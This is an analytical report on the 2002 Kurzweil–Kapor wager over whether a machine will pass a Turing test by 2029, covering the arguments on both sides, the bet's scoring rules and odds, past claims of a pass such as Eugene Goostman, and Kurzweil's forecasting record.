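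Kurzweil called this the most compelling of Kapor's arguments. He agreed that most experience is not book learning, but replied that machines would also learn by dealing with people directly and by observing vast amounts of human interaction online. This doesn't fully meet the objection, because observing an experience, such as burning one's fingers, is different from having it.

Kurzweil could have argued instead that the human foils can't put their tacit knowledge into words either, and the test consists entirely of words. Tacit knowledge can help a judge tell people from a machine only if it affects what people write, and in that case it leaves traces in text that a machine might learn it from. Kapor therefore needs knowledge that shows in a person's answers under questioning but that no machine could recover from everything people have written.

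The psychologist Robert French had been looking for such knowledge for more than a decade. *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (French, 1990) proposed "subcognitive" questions, which probe the unconscious associations people build up over a lifetime. A judge might ask both candidates to rate "Flugblogs" as the name of a breakfast cereal, or "Flugly" as a child's name for a teddy bear. A machine can't look these words up because they don't exist, but people hear "ugly" and "blob" in the first and "cuddly" in the second, and their ratings tend to agree.

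Ordinary words also work. No definition of dry leaves includes the fact that children hide in piles of them, yet most people would give dry leaves a few points out of ten as a hiding place. French's judge would ask a group of people 50 to 100 such questions before the test and then see which candidate's ratings came closer to the group's average. French thought that candidate would almost certainly be the human.

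French also suggested measuring reaction times. People recognise "butter" as a word faster if they have just seen "bread", and he thought a machine could not know the strength of all such links. This method would be hard to use in the bet, where candidates reply by typed message and a machine can set its own delay. The rating questions would fit easily into a two-hour interview.

In *Peeking behind the screen*, French (2000) later claimed that subcognitive questions could even reveal physical differences between the candidates. By then the claim was specific enough to test on a real program.

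Peter Turney, a Canadian computer scientist, did so in September 2001, seven months before Kapor's essay. In *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, Turney (2001) used a program that measured how often words occur near each other on the roughly 350 million web pages that the AltaVista search engine covered. The same method had correctly answered 74% of the synonym questions on an English test for foreign students, where applicants to American colleges averaged 64.5%.

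To rate "Flugly", Turney looked for words beginning with "Flu" within ten words of "actress", "accountant" or "bear". He restricted each search to pages that contained a context word, such as "glamorous" for the actress. He then converted the shares to a scale from 1 to 10.

| "Flugly" as a name for | Pages with a "Flu" word nearby | Pages in the comparison | Share | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
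| a glamorous actress | 1 | 12,216 | 0.008% | 1 |
| an accountant in a comedy film | 4 | 21,682 | 0.018% | 2 |
| a teddy bear | 421 | 508,833 | 0.083% | 10 |

French had called the name awful for the actress, good for the accountant and perfectly appropriate for the bear. The program ranked the three in the same order, and according to Turney, French seemed to agree that its answers looked human.

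The result is weaker than it looks in the table. Turney's scale automatically gave the lowest share a 1 and the highest a 10. A rating of 2 for the accountant is a poor match for "good", and two more pages about actresses would have put the actress ahead. Turney also translated the questions into searches himself, though he fixed his method in advance and allowed himself only one attempt at each.

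French's side answered within weeks. *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions* (2001) reports that the program failed even on simple subcognitive questions because it could not take account of how the words in a question relate to each other and to their context. French's side added that even if a computer could answer many such questions, a clever judge would still recognize it as a computer.

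This is hard to dispute as a verdict on Turney's program, but the experiment gave a reason to doubt Kapor's claim that tacit knowledge "will not be found in books". Presumably nobody had written that Flugly suits a teddy bear better than a film star, yet a crude count of neighbouring words suggested it does. In 2002 nobody knew how much more a better method could extract from more text. Language models have since made it possible to test this.

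### Past failures and the brain as a computer

Kapor also complained of over-optimism in AI, a point separate from his argument about human experience. In the 1950s, programs that played checkers and proved geometry theorems began to approach human performance, and some researchers expected intelligent machines to follow, but they did not. In the 1980s, investors backed companies that built expert systems, programs meant to match human specialists. Many of those companies failed when the programs proved unreliable outside narrow fields.

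Kurzweil agreed with Kapor about expert systems and said that much criticism of AI was really criticism of this one approach. He thought human intelligence depends on recognising patterns rather than following rules, and expected future machines to work the same way. He complained that Kapor had overlooked the hundreds of uses of "narrow AI", programs that do a single job such as helping with medical diagnosis or designing jet engines.

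Knowing why an old method failed is useful, but it doesn't show that a new one will succeed by a particular date. Supporters of expert systems had also explained earlier disappointments, by saying that the programs lacked specialist knowledge. The record of past forecasts about what machines can do and when is directly relevant to the bet. It suggests that forecasts like Kurzweil's tend to come true late, though it can't show how late this one will be.

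Kurzweil's answer to history was that the future would move faster. He held that the pace of technical change doubles every decade, so the thirty years after 2002 would bring as much progress as 140 years at the 2002 pace. He seems to have counted each decade at the pace it reaches by its end:

10 × 2 + 10 × 4 + 10 × 8 = 140 years

If the pace rises smoothly instead, the total is 10 × (2³ − 1) / ln 2, or about 101 years, which would still be a great deal of progress. But computing power had also grown exponentially during the decades when AI disappointed its supporters, so faster technical change in general did not guarantee progress towards machines that could hold a conversation.

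Kapor also attacked the idea that the brain is a kind of computer. He wrote that scientists have often borrowed metaphors from the technology of their time, such as the heart as a pump and the brain as a telephone switchboard, and have had to drop them after stretching them too far. He predicted that the same would happen to the computer metaphor. The heart was a poor example, since it really is a pump and doctors still treat it as one. His more careful argument was that Kurzweil was assuming, and nobody had shown, that copying the brain's information processing would reproduce what people do when they are conscious.

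Kurzweil took this as a suggestion that the brain contains some other "stuff" that engineers cannot recreate. He wrote that there was no evidence for the physicist Roger Penrose's proposal that tiny tubes inside neurons use quantum effects, and that if it proved true, engineers could use the same effects, as they already do in transistors. If the missing ingredient were a soul, he argued, its absence might matter to consciousness but would not stop a machine from performing well enough to pass the test. He added that the machines he had in mind would work in parallel and organise themselves, unlike the computers of 2002.

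Even if Kapor was right about the metaphor, that would not win him the bet. His objection counts against reverse engineering the brain, Kurzweil's preferred route, but the rules allow any nonbiological machine, so a program that used no neuroscience could pass.

### "No set of tricks"

Kurzweil's claim that passing the test would demonstrate human-level intelligence depends on his belief that "no set of tricks or simpler algorithms" could get a machine through a properly designed Turing test without fully human-level intelligence. He meant algorithms simpler than those behind human intelligence.

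He supported this by pointing to the breadth of the conversation. People jump from one subject to another, so a competent judge can quickly touch on every area of human knowledge. A programmer can prepare stock answers on a few topics, but not on every topic and every connection between topics.

That is a good reason to expect simple tricks to fail, but a weaker reason to expect the same of more sophisticated methods that don't resemble human thinking. Kurzweil himself wrote that the chess champion Garry Kasparov had found Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat him in 1997, indistinguishable from a human master, and he counted this as passing a "narrow" Turing test. But Deep Blue searched up to about 200 million positions a second, which no human player does, so a very different method produced play of human quality. Kurzweil's argument requires conversation to differ from chess in this respect,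 and the only reason he gave was that conversation is broader.

The phrase "properly designed" also means that if a machine passed by shallow methods, a defender of the premise could always say the test was badly designed. To prevent this, he would have to define a proper design in advance, which the rules of the bet at least attempt to do.

Kapor did not contest in his essay the premise that only human-level intelligence can pass the test. He had no need to, because the premise makes a pass harder to achieve, which suits his side of the bet. French, who thought that no machine without human experience could pass, agreed that any machine that did pass would be intelligent. He compared the test to a test for flight that an object passes only if radar cannot tell it from a seagull. Anything that passes can fly, but aeroplanes fail even though they can fly too.

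Kurzweil would still win the bet if a machine fooled the judges with tricks, but that would show he was wrong about what passing the test means.

### Inventing a life

In his response to Kapor, Kurzweil accepted that having to invent a human past makes the test harder for a machine. He observed that most people could not present a fictional life that is both believable and consistent. He concluded that a machine would "need to surpass native human intelligence in order to pass for a human", and wrote that he was betting on this.

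He was right that the machine has an extra task, but his conclusion is too broad. A machine could be better than most people at keeping up a false biography without being better at science or at planning a business. Part of the task may be easier for a computer, which can keep an exact record of everything it has told the judge. Making the story believable is harder, and Kapor's point about experience applies here. For example, a candidate who claims to have grown up on a farm should know which chores a child would hate.

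By this argument, Kurzweil's bet also required more than his prediction did, because he would lose if a machine only matched human ability. He did not expect this to cause much delay, because he thought a machine at human level would "necessarily soar past it". Electronic circuits were already ten million times faster than the connections between neurons, and machines could share what they learned instantly. But speed and encyclopaedic knowledge don't make a machine's account of an invented childhood more convincing.

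## The rules of the bet, step by step

Kapor and Kurzweil needed a test that both would accept, so Kurzweil prepared the rules in consultation with Kapor. The negotiations took months, as Kurzweil recalled in *My view on the chatbot claiming to pass the Turing test* (2014), and even "human" and "machine" were hard to define. The two men had to decide whether a judge could have any nonbiological help with thinking, and whether the machine could have biological parts.

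The rules Kurzweil and Kapor published in April 2002 cover the interviews, the scoring and the deadline. The two men left the details to a committee, which will write its own instructions for each test. Several of the committee's decisions could determine who wins.

### Humans and computers

The committee members, judges and foils must all be Humans. Kurzweil defines a Human as a biological person, as the term was understood in 2001, whose intelligence has not been enhanced by machines. The definition rules out internal aids, such as neural implants, and external ones, such as computers. It also excludes anyone genetically enhanced beyond the level of people in 2001.

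The ban on outside computers must mean that the judges and foils can't use a computer to help them think, since they have to type their messages on something. A judge may not paste a suspicious reply into a detection program, and a foil may not look up an answer or have a chatbot write it. It is less clear whether the ban disqualifies people who rely on search engines and chatbots in their daily lives. That would exclude most of the people the committee might want in 2029, so the committee will probably apply the ban only during the interviews.

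The rules define a Computer as any nonbiological intelligence, built with any technology, that contains no person and no living neurons. A hidden typist or living tissue, such as the lobster neurons in the San Diego experiment, would disqualify the machine, but software that imitates neurons is allowed. Kurzweil and Kapor set no limit on size or price, so a machine that fills a data centre is eligible. The bet does not require the $1,000 computer of Kurzweil's hardware forecast.

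The rules also didn't forbid the machine from searching the internet during an interview, which the foils can't do. Searching would help with questions about current events, but a candidate who knows too much can look suspicious. *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber, 1994) describes the first Loebner Prize contest, held in Boston in 1991, where three of the ten judges mistook a woman chatting about Shakespeare for a computer. At least one of them thought no human would know so much about Shakespeare.

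### The committee

The committee has three members. Kurzweil and Kapor each take a seat or name someone to fill it, and together they choose a third person to represent a "middle ground" position. If they can't agree on that person, the Long Now Foundation chooses.

The committee appoints the judges and the foils. It also specifies the equipment, writes the instructions for everyone taking part and checks that the test is run honestly. Its main goal is to prevent cheating. A person could type the machine's replies, but there are less obvious ways to cheat. For example, a foil who deliberately answered like a chatbot would make the machine look better by comparison. If the published rules don't cover something, the committee should follow Turing's 1950 paper as best it can.

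The rules leave the committee to work out its own procedure for breaking deadlocks and don't establish majority voting. The members could presumably fail to agree on a procedure. If they vote by majority, the third member will decide every question on which the two bettors disagree, including the choice of judges.

The committee can add details, but it can't normally rewrite the published rules. Only Kurzweil and Kapor can do so, by agreement, unless one of them is unavailable, in which case the power passes to the committee. Even then, a change needs one of four grounds:

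- the rules are inconsistent;
- they conflict with Turing's intent of "determining human-level intelligence in a machine";
- they are unfair;
- they are infeasible to implement.

Turing's intent is the loosest ground for changing the rules, because Turing set no pass mark. But as long as Kurzweil and Kapor are both available, either can veto any change. Kurzweil republished the rules in July 2020 with the procedure unchanged.

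### Calling a session

The bet's test takes place in sessions of at least three trials. Each trial is a full round of interviews followed by a vote.

Kurzweil or his designee, any other committee member, or the Long Now Foundation can call a session before the final one in 2029. Whoever calls it selects or provides the machine. Anyone other than the foundation who calls a session must also pay for it or raise the money. The foundation can decline to run more than two early sessions if it decides that more would be too great an administrative burden.

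Repeated testing favours Kurzweil because he wins if a machine passes at any time before the end of 2029. If a session fails, he loses only money and one of the places that the foundation has to provide. Kapor wins if no machine has passed by the deadline, even if nobody manages to complete a test.

Kapor could also call an early session, with a machine of his choice. The wording suggests that his session would count towards the two, so he could use one up on a weak machine. He would have to pay for the session, and the foundation could still agree to run another.

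### Twenty-four hours of conversation

Each trial has three judges and four candidates: one machine and three human foils. The judges must not know the foils personally or by reputation, since a judge who recognised a friend's writing style could tell at once that the candidate was human.

Every judge interviews every candidate for two hours, in text messages like those of a 2001 chat program. The total is:

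3 judges × 4 candidates × 2 hours = 24 hours per trial

In one trial, each judge asks questions for eight hours and each candidate answers for six. A session of three trials takes at least 72 hours of interviews.

At the pace of Rahimov and colleagues' five-minute chats, a two-hour interview would contain more than 300 messages. The length gives a judge time to return to a subject after an hour, to teach the candidate a game and then play it, or to ask for an opinion and argue against it. A machine that can handle each question separately may still contradict itself or repeat a phrase too often.

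The machine and the foils all have the task of responding in as human a way as possible. None of them has to tell the truth, about their histories or anything else. A foil who invents a life story unconvincingly may seem more like a machine than one who answers honestly, so the committee would be wise to tell the foils that they don't have to invent anything.

A judge votes only after finishing all four interviews, so the bet's test works like a three-party test, except that the judge compares the machine with three people instead of one.

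### The two pass conditions

At the end of a trial, each judge labels each of the four candidates human or machine and ranks them from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The machine has to meet one condition based on the labels and another based on the ranks.

To meet the verdict condition, the machine must get at least two of the three judges to label it human. To meet the rank condition, the machine's median rank must equal or exceed the median rank of at least two of the three foils. The median is the middle of the three judges' ranks when sorted, so ranks of 3, 2 and 3 have a median of 3.

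A trial might end with these ranks:

| Candidate | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Foil A | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Foil B | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Foil C | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The machine's median rank of 3 is below foil A's but above foil B's and foil C's, so the machine meets the rank condition. If each judge labels only the lowest-ranked candidate a machine, judges 1 and 2 pick foil C and judge 3 picks foil B. All three judges then call the machine human, and it passes the trial.

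A machine can also convince every judge and still fail. Suppose that all three judges label all four candidates human but find the machine the least human of them:

| Candidate | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Foil A | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Foil B | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Foil C | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

This machine meets the verdict condition three votes to none, but it fails the trial because all three foils have a higher median. The rank condition protects Kapor against judges who say "human" whenever in doubt.

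The verdict condition protects Kapor from losing on the rankings of very suspicious judges. In the trial that the machine passed, if judges 1 and 2 had believed that only their top-ranked candidate was a person and labelled the other three as machines, the machine would have failed with the same ranks.

The first Loebner contest used a similar ballot. Shieber reports that each judge ranked the terminals from least to most human, then drew a line between the computers and the people. The bet counts both the ranking and the classification, but the Loebner prize went to the program with the highest average rank, regardless of where the judges drew the line.

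Also, because the rules use medians and majorities, no single judge can decide the result. If one judge identifies the machine and ranks it last, it still passes if the other two call it human and give it a 3 or a 4. Kapor therefore needs two smart judges, although his essay relied on one.

### The odds for a perfect imitation

A simple calculation shows that a machine could fail under the scoring rules even if judges couldn't reliably tell it from a human. The calculation is original to this report and does not come from the rules or from either man's essays.

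Suppose the machine writes exactly like the foils. The judges then cannot tell them apart, so each judge ranks the four candidates in a random order, independently of the other judges. Suppose also that each judge labels only the lowest-ranked candidate a machine.

Each judge calls the machine human with a probability of 3/4. The chance that at least two of the three do so is:

(3/4)³ + 3 × (3/4)² × (1/4) = 27/32, or about 84%

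The rank condition is harder to meet, and the result depends on the machine's median:

- With a median of 3 or 4, the machine always meets it. Only a foil with a median of 4 could beat a machine with a median of 3, and no two candidates can both have a median of 4, because each would need the top rank from two of the three judges. The machine gets a median of 3 or 4 whenever at least two judges put it in the top half, which happens half the time.
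- With a median of 1, it always fails. At least two judges have then ranked it last, which leaves at most one last place for any foil, so every foil has a higher median.
- With a median of 2, it usually fails. It passes only if at least two foils have medians no higher than 2.

The machine's chance of passing with a median of 2 is the product of three probabilities. Exactly one judge must put the machine in the top half (3/8), and the other two must not both rank it last (3/4). Those two must also each put a different foil in the bottom half with the machine, and the first judge must put the third foil in the top half, so that only one foil has a median above 2 (2/9). The product is 3/8 × 3/4 × 2/9 = 1/16.

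The machine therefore has a 1/2 + 1/16 = 9/16 chance, or about 56%, of meeting the rank condition. Any machine that meets it has received at least two ranks above last place, so under these assumptions it also meets the verdict condition. The chance of meeting both is also 9/16.

A perfect imitation of a person would fail seven trials out of sixteen, as would a fourth human in the machine's place, because the machine must match or beat two of the three foils. That roughly means finishing in the top half of a group of four. Kurzweil could object that this standard is unfair or departs from Turing's intent. Either is grounds for a change, but he would need Kapor's consent.

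A machine can improve its odds by seeming more human than the average foil. This is possible because real foils get bored, give short answers or, like the woman at the Loebner contest, know too much about Shakespeare to seem human.

### How many trials must the machine pass?

A session has at least three trials, but Kurzweil and Kapor didn't specify how to combine the results. This may be the most serious omission in the rules.

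The table gives the chances of passing a three-trial session under different ways of counting. One column is for the perfect imitation. The other is for a weaker machine that each judge ranks last half the time (twice as often as chance) and otherwise ranks 2, 3 or 4 at random. The calculation again assumes that the judges and the trials are independent, and that each judge labels only the lowest-ranked candidate a machine.

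| | Perfect imitation | Weaker machine |
|---|---|---|
| Passes a single trial | 56% | 30% |
| Passes a session if it must pass all three trials | 18% | 3% |
| Passes a session if it must pass at least two | 59% | 22% |
| Passes a session if one is enough | 92% | 66% |

The number of trials a machine has to pass matters more here than how hard it is to tell from a person. Even a machine that judges can often pick out will probably pass if it needs only one trial, and one that nobody can tell from a person will probably fail if it needs all three.

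Kurzweil could claim that a single successful trial is enough, because the rules define a pass by the votes at the end of one set of interviews and award him the bet if a machine passes "as described above". Kapor could reply that there would be little reason to require at least three trials if one lucky result decided the bet. Passing two out of three is the obvious compromise. The committee might also pool the votes from all the trials, which would reduce the effect of luck.

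Several sessions would raise the odds further. If the foundation ran two early sessions and the final one, and each required two passes out of three, the perfect imitation would have a 93% chance of passing at least once, and the weaker machine 52%. These figures assume that the machine does not improve between sessions, although anyone trying to win the bet for Kurzweil would replace it with a better one.

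It is also unclear whether the same people serve in all three trials. Returning judges would remember the candidates' styles, and a judge who had identified the machine on the first day would look for it again on the second. If the judges repeated their votes, the later trials would add no information, and the perfect imitation would have a 56% chance of passing the session under every counting rule. Using new judges and foils for each trial would avoid this, but the committee would have to recruit eighteen people instead of six.

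A similar problem arises if the judges can talk to each other before they vote. They could expose a machine that told one of them it grew up in Ohio and another that it grew up in Kent. The rules have each judge give a separate verdict but don't forbid them to discuss their interviews first.

### The choice of judges

The committee must use its "best judgment" in appointing the judges, but the rules don't require judges to have any particular knowledge or skill. Kapor's essay mentions a "smart" judge and Kurzweil's a "competent" one, but the rules include neither requirement.

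Kurzweil knew how much the choice of judges and the length of the test could matter. In his 1990 book, he wrote that the technology of the time was already close to passing a test with sufficiently naive judges and little time for questions. He also mentioned Hubert Dreyfus, a persistent critic of AI, as the opposite kind of judge. Dreyfus had said that if a machine fooled him as the judge, he would concede that he had been wrong for his entire career.

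The first Loebner contest shows how untrained judges can be fooled. According to Shieber, the organisers recruited the judges through a newspaper job advertisement that asked for little more than typing ability, and chose people with no special expertise in computer science. Five of the ten judges took the winning program for a human. It specialised in "whimsical conversation", so its nonsense seemed deliberate, and many of its replies just repeated the judge's words with the pronouns changed. People who knew about computers could easily tell the programs from the humans.

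A panel of three drawn at random from those ten judges would have had an even chance of including at least two whom the program had fooled, enough to meet the verdict condition. The comparison is generous to the program, because the judges had only about seven minutes with each candidate, had to stay on one topic, and were forbidden by the organisers to use "trickery or guile". When Shieber asked the winning programmer how he would expose his own program, the programmer suggested typing gibberish to see whether the program repeated it later, which was against the rules.

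The bet has no such restriction, and judges may raise any subject. But the committee writes the judges' instructions and could add one. An instruction to converse naturally would take away some of a good judge's best methods, even though it sounds harmless. A judge who spends the two hours on small talk will learn little, so Kapor's side would have good reason to insist on experienced questioners who can ask whatever they like.

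### What the judges know

In the usual account of the Turing test, such as the one in *Learning to Play* (2026), the judge knows that one of the two candidates is a machine. The bet's rules don't settle whether the judges will know that exactly one of their four candidates is a machine.

If the judges know that exactly one of the four candidates is a machine, they can find it by elimination. A judge who is sure that the other three are human doesn't need to catch the machine in a mistake. Knowing the number also prevents a judge from labelling everyone human out of politeness or doubt.

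But if a judge believes that there is exactly one machine and mistakes a foil for it, the judge has to label the real machine human. Shieber described a related problem at the 1991 contest. The organisers had told the judges that at least two candidates were people, and then equipment failures reduced the number of people to exactly two. A judge who mistook one of them for a computer had to call a program human to follow the instructions. The contest's organiser, the psychologist Robert Epstein, acknowledged that this could have forced a wrong answer in two cases.

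Judges who don't know how many candidates are machines can label as many as they like as machines, and suspicious judges make the test much harder. A machine that imitates a human perfectly has a 9/16 chance of passing a trial if each judge labels nobody or only the lowest-ranked candidate a machine. Its chance falls to 1/2 if each judge labels the lowest two as machines, and to 5/32, or about 16%, if each accepts only the top candidate as human.

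The number of computers would be hard to keep secret, because the rules have been public since 2002 and specify three human foils and one computer. The committee also has a duty to follow Turing's paper, in which the judge knows the number, and this is another reason to tell the judges.

### Who supplies the machine

The person who calls an early session chooses the machine, but it isn't clear who chooses it for the final session in 2029. Kurzweil could call that session himself and would then choose, but another committee member or the foundation might call it first. Each trial has room for only one machine, and the rules give no procedure for choosing if several companies offer one.

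The choice includes a model's instructions as well as the model itself, because instructions can change its results enormously. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), OpenAI's GPT-4 was judged human 6% to 50% of the time, depending on its instructions, compared with 66% for the human participants. Whoever prepares the machine for the bet will need time to test different personas on practice judges, and must be allowed to change behavior its maker has trained into it. If the foundation used a popular chatbot with its default settings, Kapor could win against a model that would have passed with better preparation.

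## Early claims of a pass and Kurzweil's record as a forecaster (2002 to 2022)

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil again predicted that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. He expected an effective model of human intelligence by the mid-2020s.

Kurzweil deserves credit for sticking to 2029, because a forecaster who always puts human-level AI twenty years away can never be proved wrong. But he also kept that date when the $1,000 computer with the brain's capacity failed to arrive on time, so his consistency doesn't show that events were matching his forecasts.

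In his 2005 book, as in 1990, Kurzweil predicted premature claims that a machine had passed the Turing test. He wrote that people define the test differently, so machines able to pass it "will not arrive on a single day". This time he added that knowledgeable observers, "probably including myself", would debunk the early claims.

### Watson

In February 2011 IBM's Watson beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter at *Jeopardy!*, a quiz whose clues are full of puns, riddles and allusions. Kurzweil took this as progress towards the Turing test. Watson had drawn its knowledge from about 200 million pages of text, including Wikipedia, much as he had predicted in 2002 that machines would educate themselves by reading. In *How to Create a Mind* (2012), he rejected the complaint that Watson only handled statistics and understood nothing, arguing that the brain's workings could be described in the same way.

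Watson's win is weaker evidence of conversational ability. Each clue stood alone, so the program never had to remember what it had said an hour earlier or defend an opinion. When it answered "Toronto" to a clue about U.S. cities, its opponents could not ask it to explain.

The psychologist Gary Marcus proposed a harder task in 2014, in a passage that Kurzweil reproduced on his website. A program would watch any television show or online video and answer questions about it. Marcus wrote that neither Watson nor any other existing program could come close to what a teenager can do.

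### The Loebner Prize

The organisers of the first Loebner Prize contest, in 1991, realised that no program had a chance in Turing's own game. According to Shieber, who served as a referee, they therefore limited each conversation to one topic, such as dry martinis or second-grade schoolwork. The winner received $1,500. Hugh Loebner, the maker of theatre equipment who had established the prize, reportedly set aside $100,000 for the first program to pass an unrestricted test.

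Ten judges each questioned six programs, and in 8 of the 60 cases they took the program for a person. Yet on average, the judges ranked both human foils above all six programs. As a group they could tell which candidates seemed more human, even though some of them set the cutoff between people and machines in the wrong place.

Shieber called the winner's method "parry's finesse", after PARRY, an older program that imitated a paranoid patient. Psychiatrists who read transcripts could not tell PARRY from real patients, because such patients also evade questions and change the subject. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA, answered with a parody, a simulated patient who never responds and so needs only a typewriter with no computer attached. A persona that excuses bad answers makes a test easier to pass without improving the program.

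### Eugene Goostman

The chatbot Eugene Goostman posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy writing in his second language. In June 2014 it fooled 33% of the judges in a contest held by the University of Reading at the Royal Society in London. Kevin Warwick, a professor at Reading, announced that a machine had passed the Turing test for the first time. He stressed that the conversations were unrestricted, unlike those of earlier contests.

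Warwick and Shah (2015) set out the organisers' case in full in *Passing the Turing Test Does Not Mean the End of Humanity*. They ran five-minute, three-party tests, which left about two and a half minutes for each candidate. They treated Turing's forecast as a pass mark, so a machine passed if at least 30% of judges failed to identify it. They admitted that Turing's sentence reads more like a prediction than a pass mark, but argued that he gave no other figures.

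They also quoted a later remark by Turing that the machine must fool "a considerable portion of a jury, who should not be expert about machines". This supports their use of lay judges but doesn't give a number. The remark comes from a 1952 radio discussion in which Turing also said it would be at least 100 years before a machine stood a chance with no questions barred, so he can't have thought that his forecast for the year 2000 described the same achievement.

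The scoring also helped the machine. The judges knew that each pair contained one human and one machine, but they could mark both as human or either as "unsure", and Warwick and Shah counted "unsure" as a point for the machine. This removed much of the advantage of a three-party test.

One of the ten conversations that counted toward Goostman's pass shows the effect. A judge with expertise in robotics asked both candidates their height, weight, gender and age. The human gave short, plain answers. Goostman dodged the question about weight by quoting its grandfather's advice on not volunteering information, and asked the judge some questions. The judge marked both as human. If the judge had been required to pick only one, Goostman might well have lost.

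Under this scoring, even a machine that says nothing can pass. At the same event, the chatbot Cleverbot sent only blank replies, apparently because of a technical fault, and the judge marked it "unsure". Warwick and Shah used the case to argue that passing has nothing to do with human-level intelligence, and they named Kurzweil among those who think it does. But the case is at least as good an argument against their scoring. The bet's judges have to label every candidate human or machine, so a silent machine could not gain credit by leaving them unsure.

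Warwick and Shah also conceded that machines of the time would have found a 20-minute test extremely difficult, let alone the bet's two-hour interviews.

### "Premature announcements"

Journalists soon asked whether Kapor owed $20,000. In *Did someone win $20,000 over a 12-year-old bet*, Knibbs answered that he did not, because the Reading test fell far short of the bet's conditions. Joseph Bonneau, a fellow at Princeton, told her that a machine could pass just as easily with English-speaking judges by posing as someone who speaks only Bengali. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, Kapor's chosen charity, also considered the bet open. *Press and Appearances* records that when the Long Now Foundation asked on Twitter whether the test was rigorous enough to settle the bet, Kapor replied "Not at all".

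Kurzweil agreed with him. People around the world were congratulating him on winning the bet, but he called this premature and said he was disappointed in Warwick. He thought that Goostman's age and poor English restricted the conversation, and that a machine could easily fool naive judges in five minutes.

He also published his own chat with Goostman. He asked how many marbles would be in a bowl if he added two to the two already there. The chatbot replied "Not too many" and claimed to have forgotten the exact number. It repeated this answer word for word when he asked about three boxes of two marbles each. After he told it that he lived in the capital of the United States, it complained twice that he had not said where he lived.

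Warwick and Shah criticised people who chat with a program they already know to be a program and then declare that it obviously is one. They also cited a philosophy professor and his students who took part in nine tests in 2008 and wrote that telling people from machines had been easy, although they had been right in only five. They have a point, since Kurzweil's chat can't show how often judges would be fooled. But his questions needed no special knowledge, and any judge who asked about marbles would have learnt as much as he did.

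The dispute also shows the value of fixing the rules in advance. Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, said that the test could not have been passed because human-level AI was still far away. Warwick and Shah objected to this reasoning with some justice, since a critic could use it to dismiss any pass. Kurzweil did not need this argument, because he and Kapor had published their conditions twelve years earlier. He concluded that "we have now entered the era of premature announcements" and kept his prediction of 2029.

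### The Stanford meeting

Kurzweil often recalls how isolated he was when he first predicted human-level AI by 2029. In his 2014 essay, he wrote that AI experts at a Stanford conference held after his 1999 book agreed that it would take "hundreds of years, if ever". In Worth's *The Evolution Revolution*, he added that "we took a poll" and that 25% of the experts expected it never to happen. In TIME's version, several hundred AI experts came to Stanford in 2000, and about 80% agreed that machines would reach that level but thought it would take a hundred years.

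The meeting was almost certainly the symposium "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?", held at Stanford on 1 April 2000. Kevin Kelly, who spoke there, confirms in The Technium's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter organised it. The webcast's introduction, quoted in Foresight Institute's *Controversial Spiritual Robots Debate Now Online*, starts from the books that Kurzweil and Hans Moravec had published in 1999.

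Accounts from the time don't match Kurzweil's. Ceptual Institute's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*, written by an audience member four days after the event, describes nine speakers and an overflow crowd of 700 to 800. That crowd may be the "several hundred AI experts", but the event was open to the public. Hofstadter told the audience that he had chosen speakers sympathetic to the idea of machine minds.

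The speakers also disagreed about which century intelligent machines would arrive in. Slashdot's *Summary Of Symposium On Spiritual Machines* reports that they "largely differed over the time frame", though none of them thought such machines impossible. In the transcript of his talk in organism.earth's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100*, Moravec expected robots to take thirty or forty years to develop, and said the speakers had all been discussing roughly that timescale. That can't have been true of every speaker, because according to Craig Kaplan's notes in Ceptual Institute's *Robo-Souls ... more*, the computer scientist John Holland seemed convinced that software was not improving nearly as fast as hardware.

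None of these accounts mentions a poll. Someone may have asked for a show of hands that nobody wrote down, or Kurzweil may have merged two events. The hundred years could come from the symposium's title. Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligentsia* describes a panel at Carnegie Mellon University at about the same time, where most speakers expected machines to match people within 50 years. The roboticist Raj Reddy disagreed, because he did not think society would spend billions of dollars on robots that exceed human abilities.

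Kurzweil's account of a later poll is also wrong. He wrote that AI experts at a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College settled on 25 to 50 years. AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* reports that, when asked when computers would simulate every aspect of human intelligence, 41% of respondents chose "more than 50 years" and 41% chose "never". Many respondents were probably students, and some may have taken the question to include consciousness.

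The Dartmouth figures support Kurzweil's main point that his date was much earlier than most people's, but not his account of experts' estimates moving steadily towards his, from centuries in 2000 to decades in 2006.

### How often Kurzweil has been right

Kurzweil's reputation as a forecaster rests largely on his own finding that 86% of his predictions for 2009 were entirely or essentially correct. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010), he graded 147 predictions from *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reports that in an earlier count he found 108 predictions in the same book and judged 102 of them, or 94%, entirely or essentially correct.

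Kurzweil interpreted his predictions generously. He had predicted that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery, and he counted this as correct because people carried phones in their pockets and wore iPods as pins. He had predicted that most portable computers would have no keyboard, and he counted music players and cameras as portable computers. He called a prediction essentially correct if it was still a few years from coming true, arguing that the book dated its predictions by decade.

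Kurzweil fairly complained that some critics picked out a handful of failures and ignored the rest of his predictions. But his claims about his accuracy grew over time. He told Fortune (2017) that 78% of the predictions were correct "exactly to the year", and AI for Good, a United Nations platform, quotes him as saying that 86% were. The second claim contradicts his own report, where the 86% includes the predictions that had not yet come true.

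For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, who studies AI forecasts, organised an independent grading of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009. He divided them into 172 statements, and nine volunteers graded these on a five-point scale from true to false, with "cannot decide" in the middle. One volunteer graded all 172. A second group of volunteers, recruited through another website, graded more harshly.

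| Graders | Correct | Wrong | Partly correct or undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
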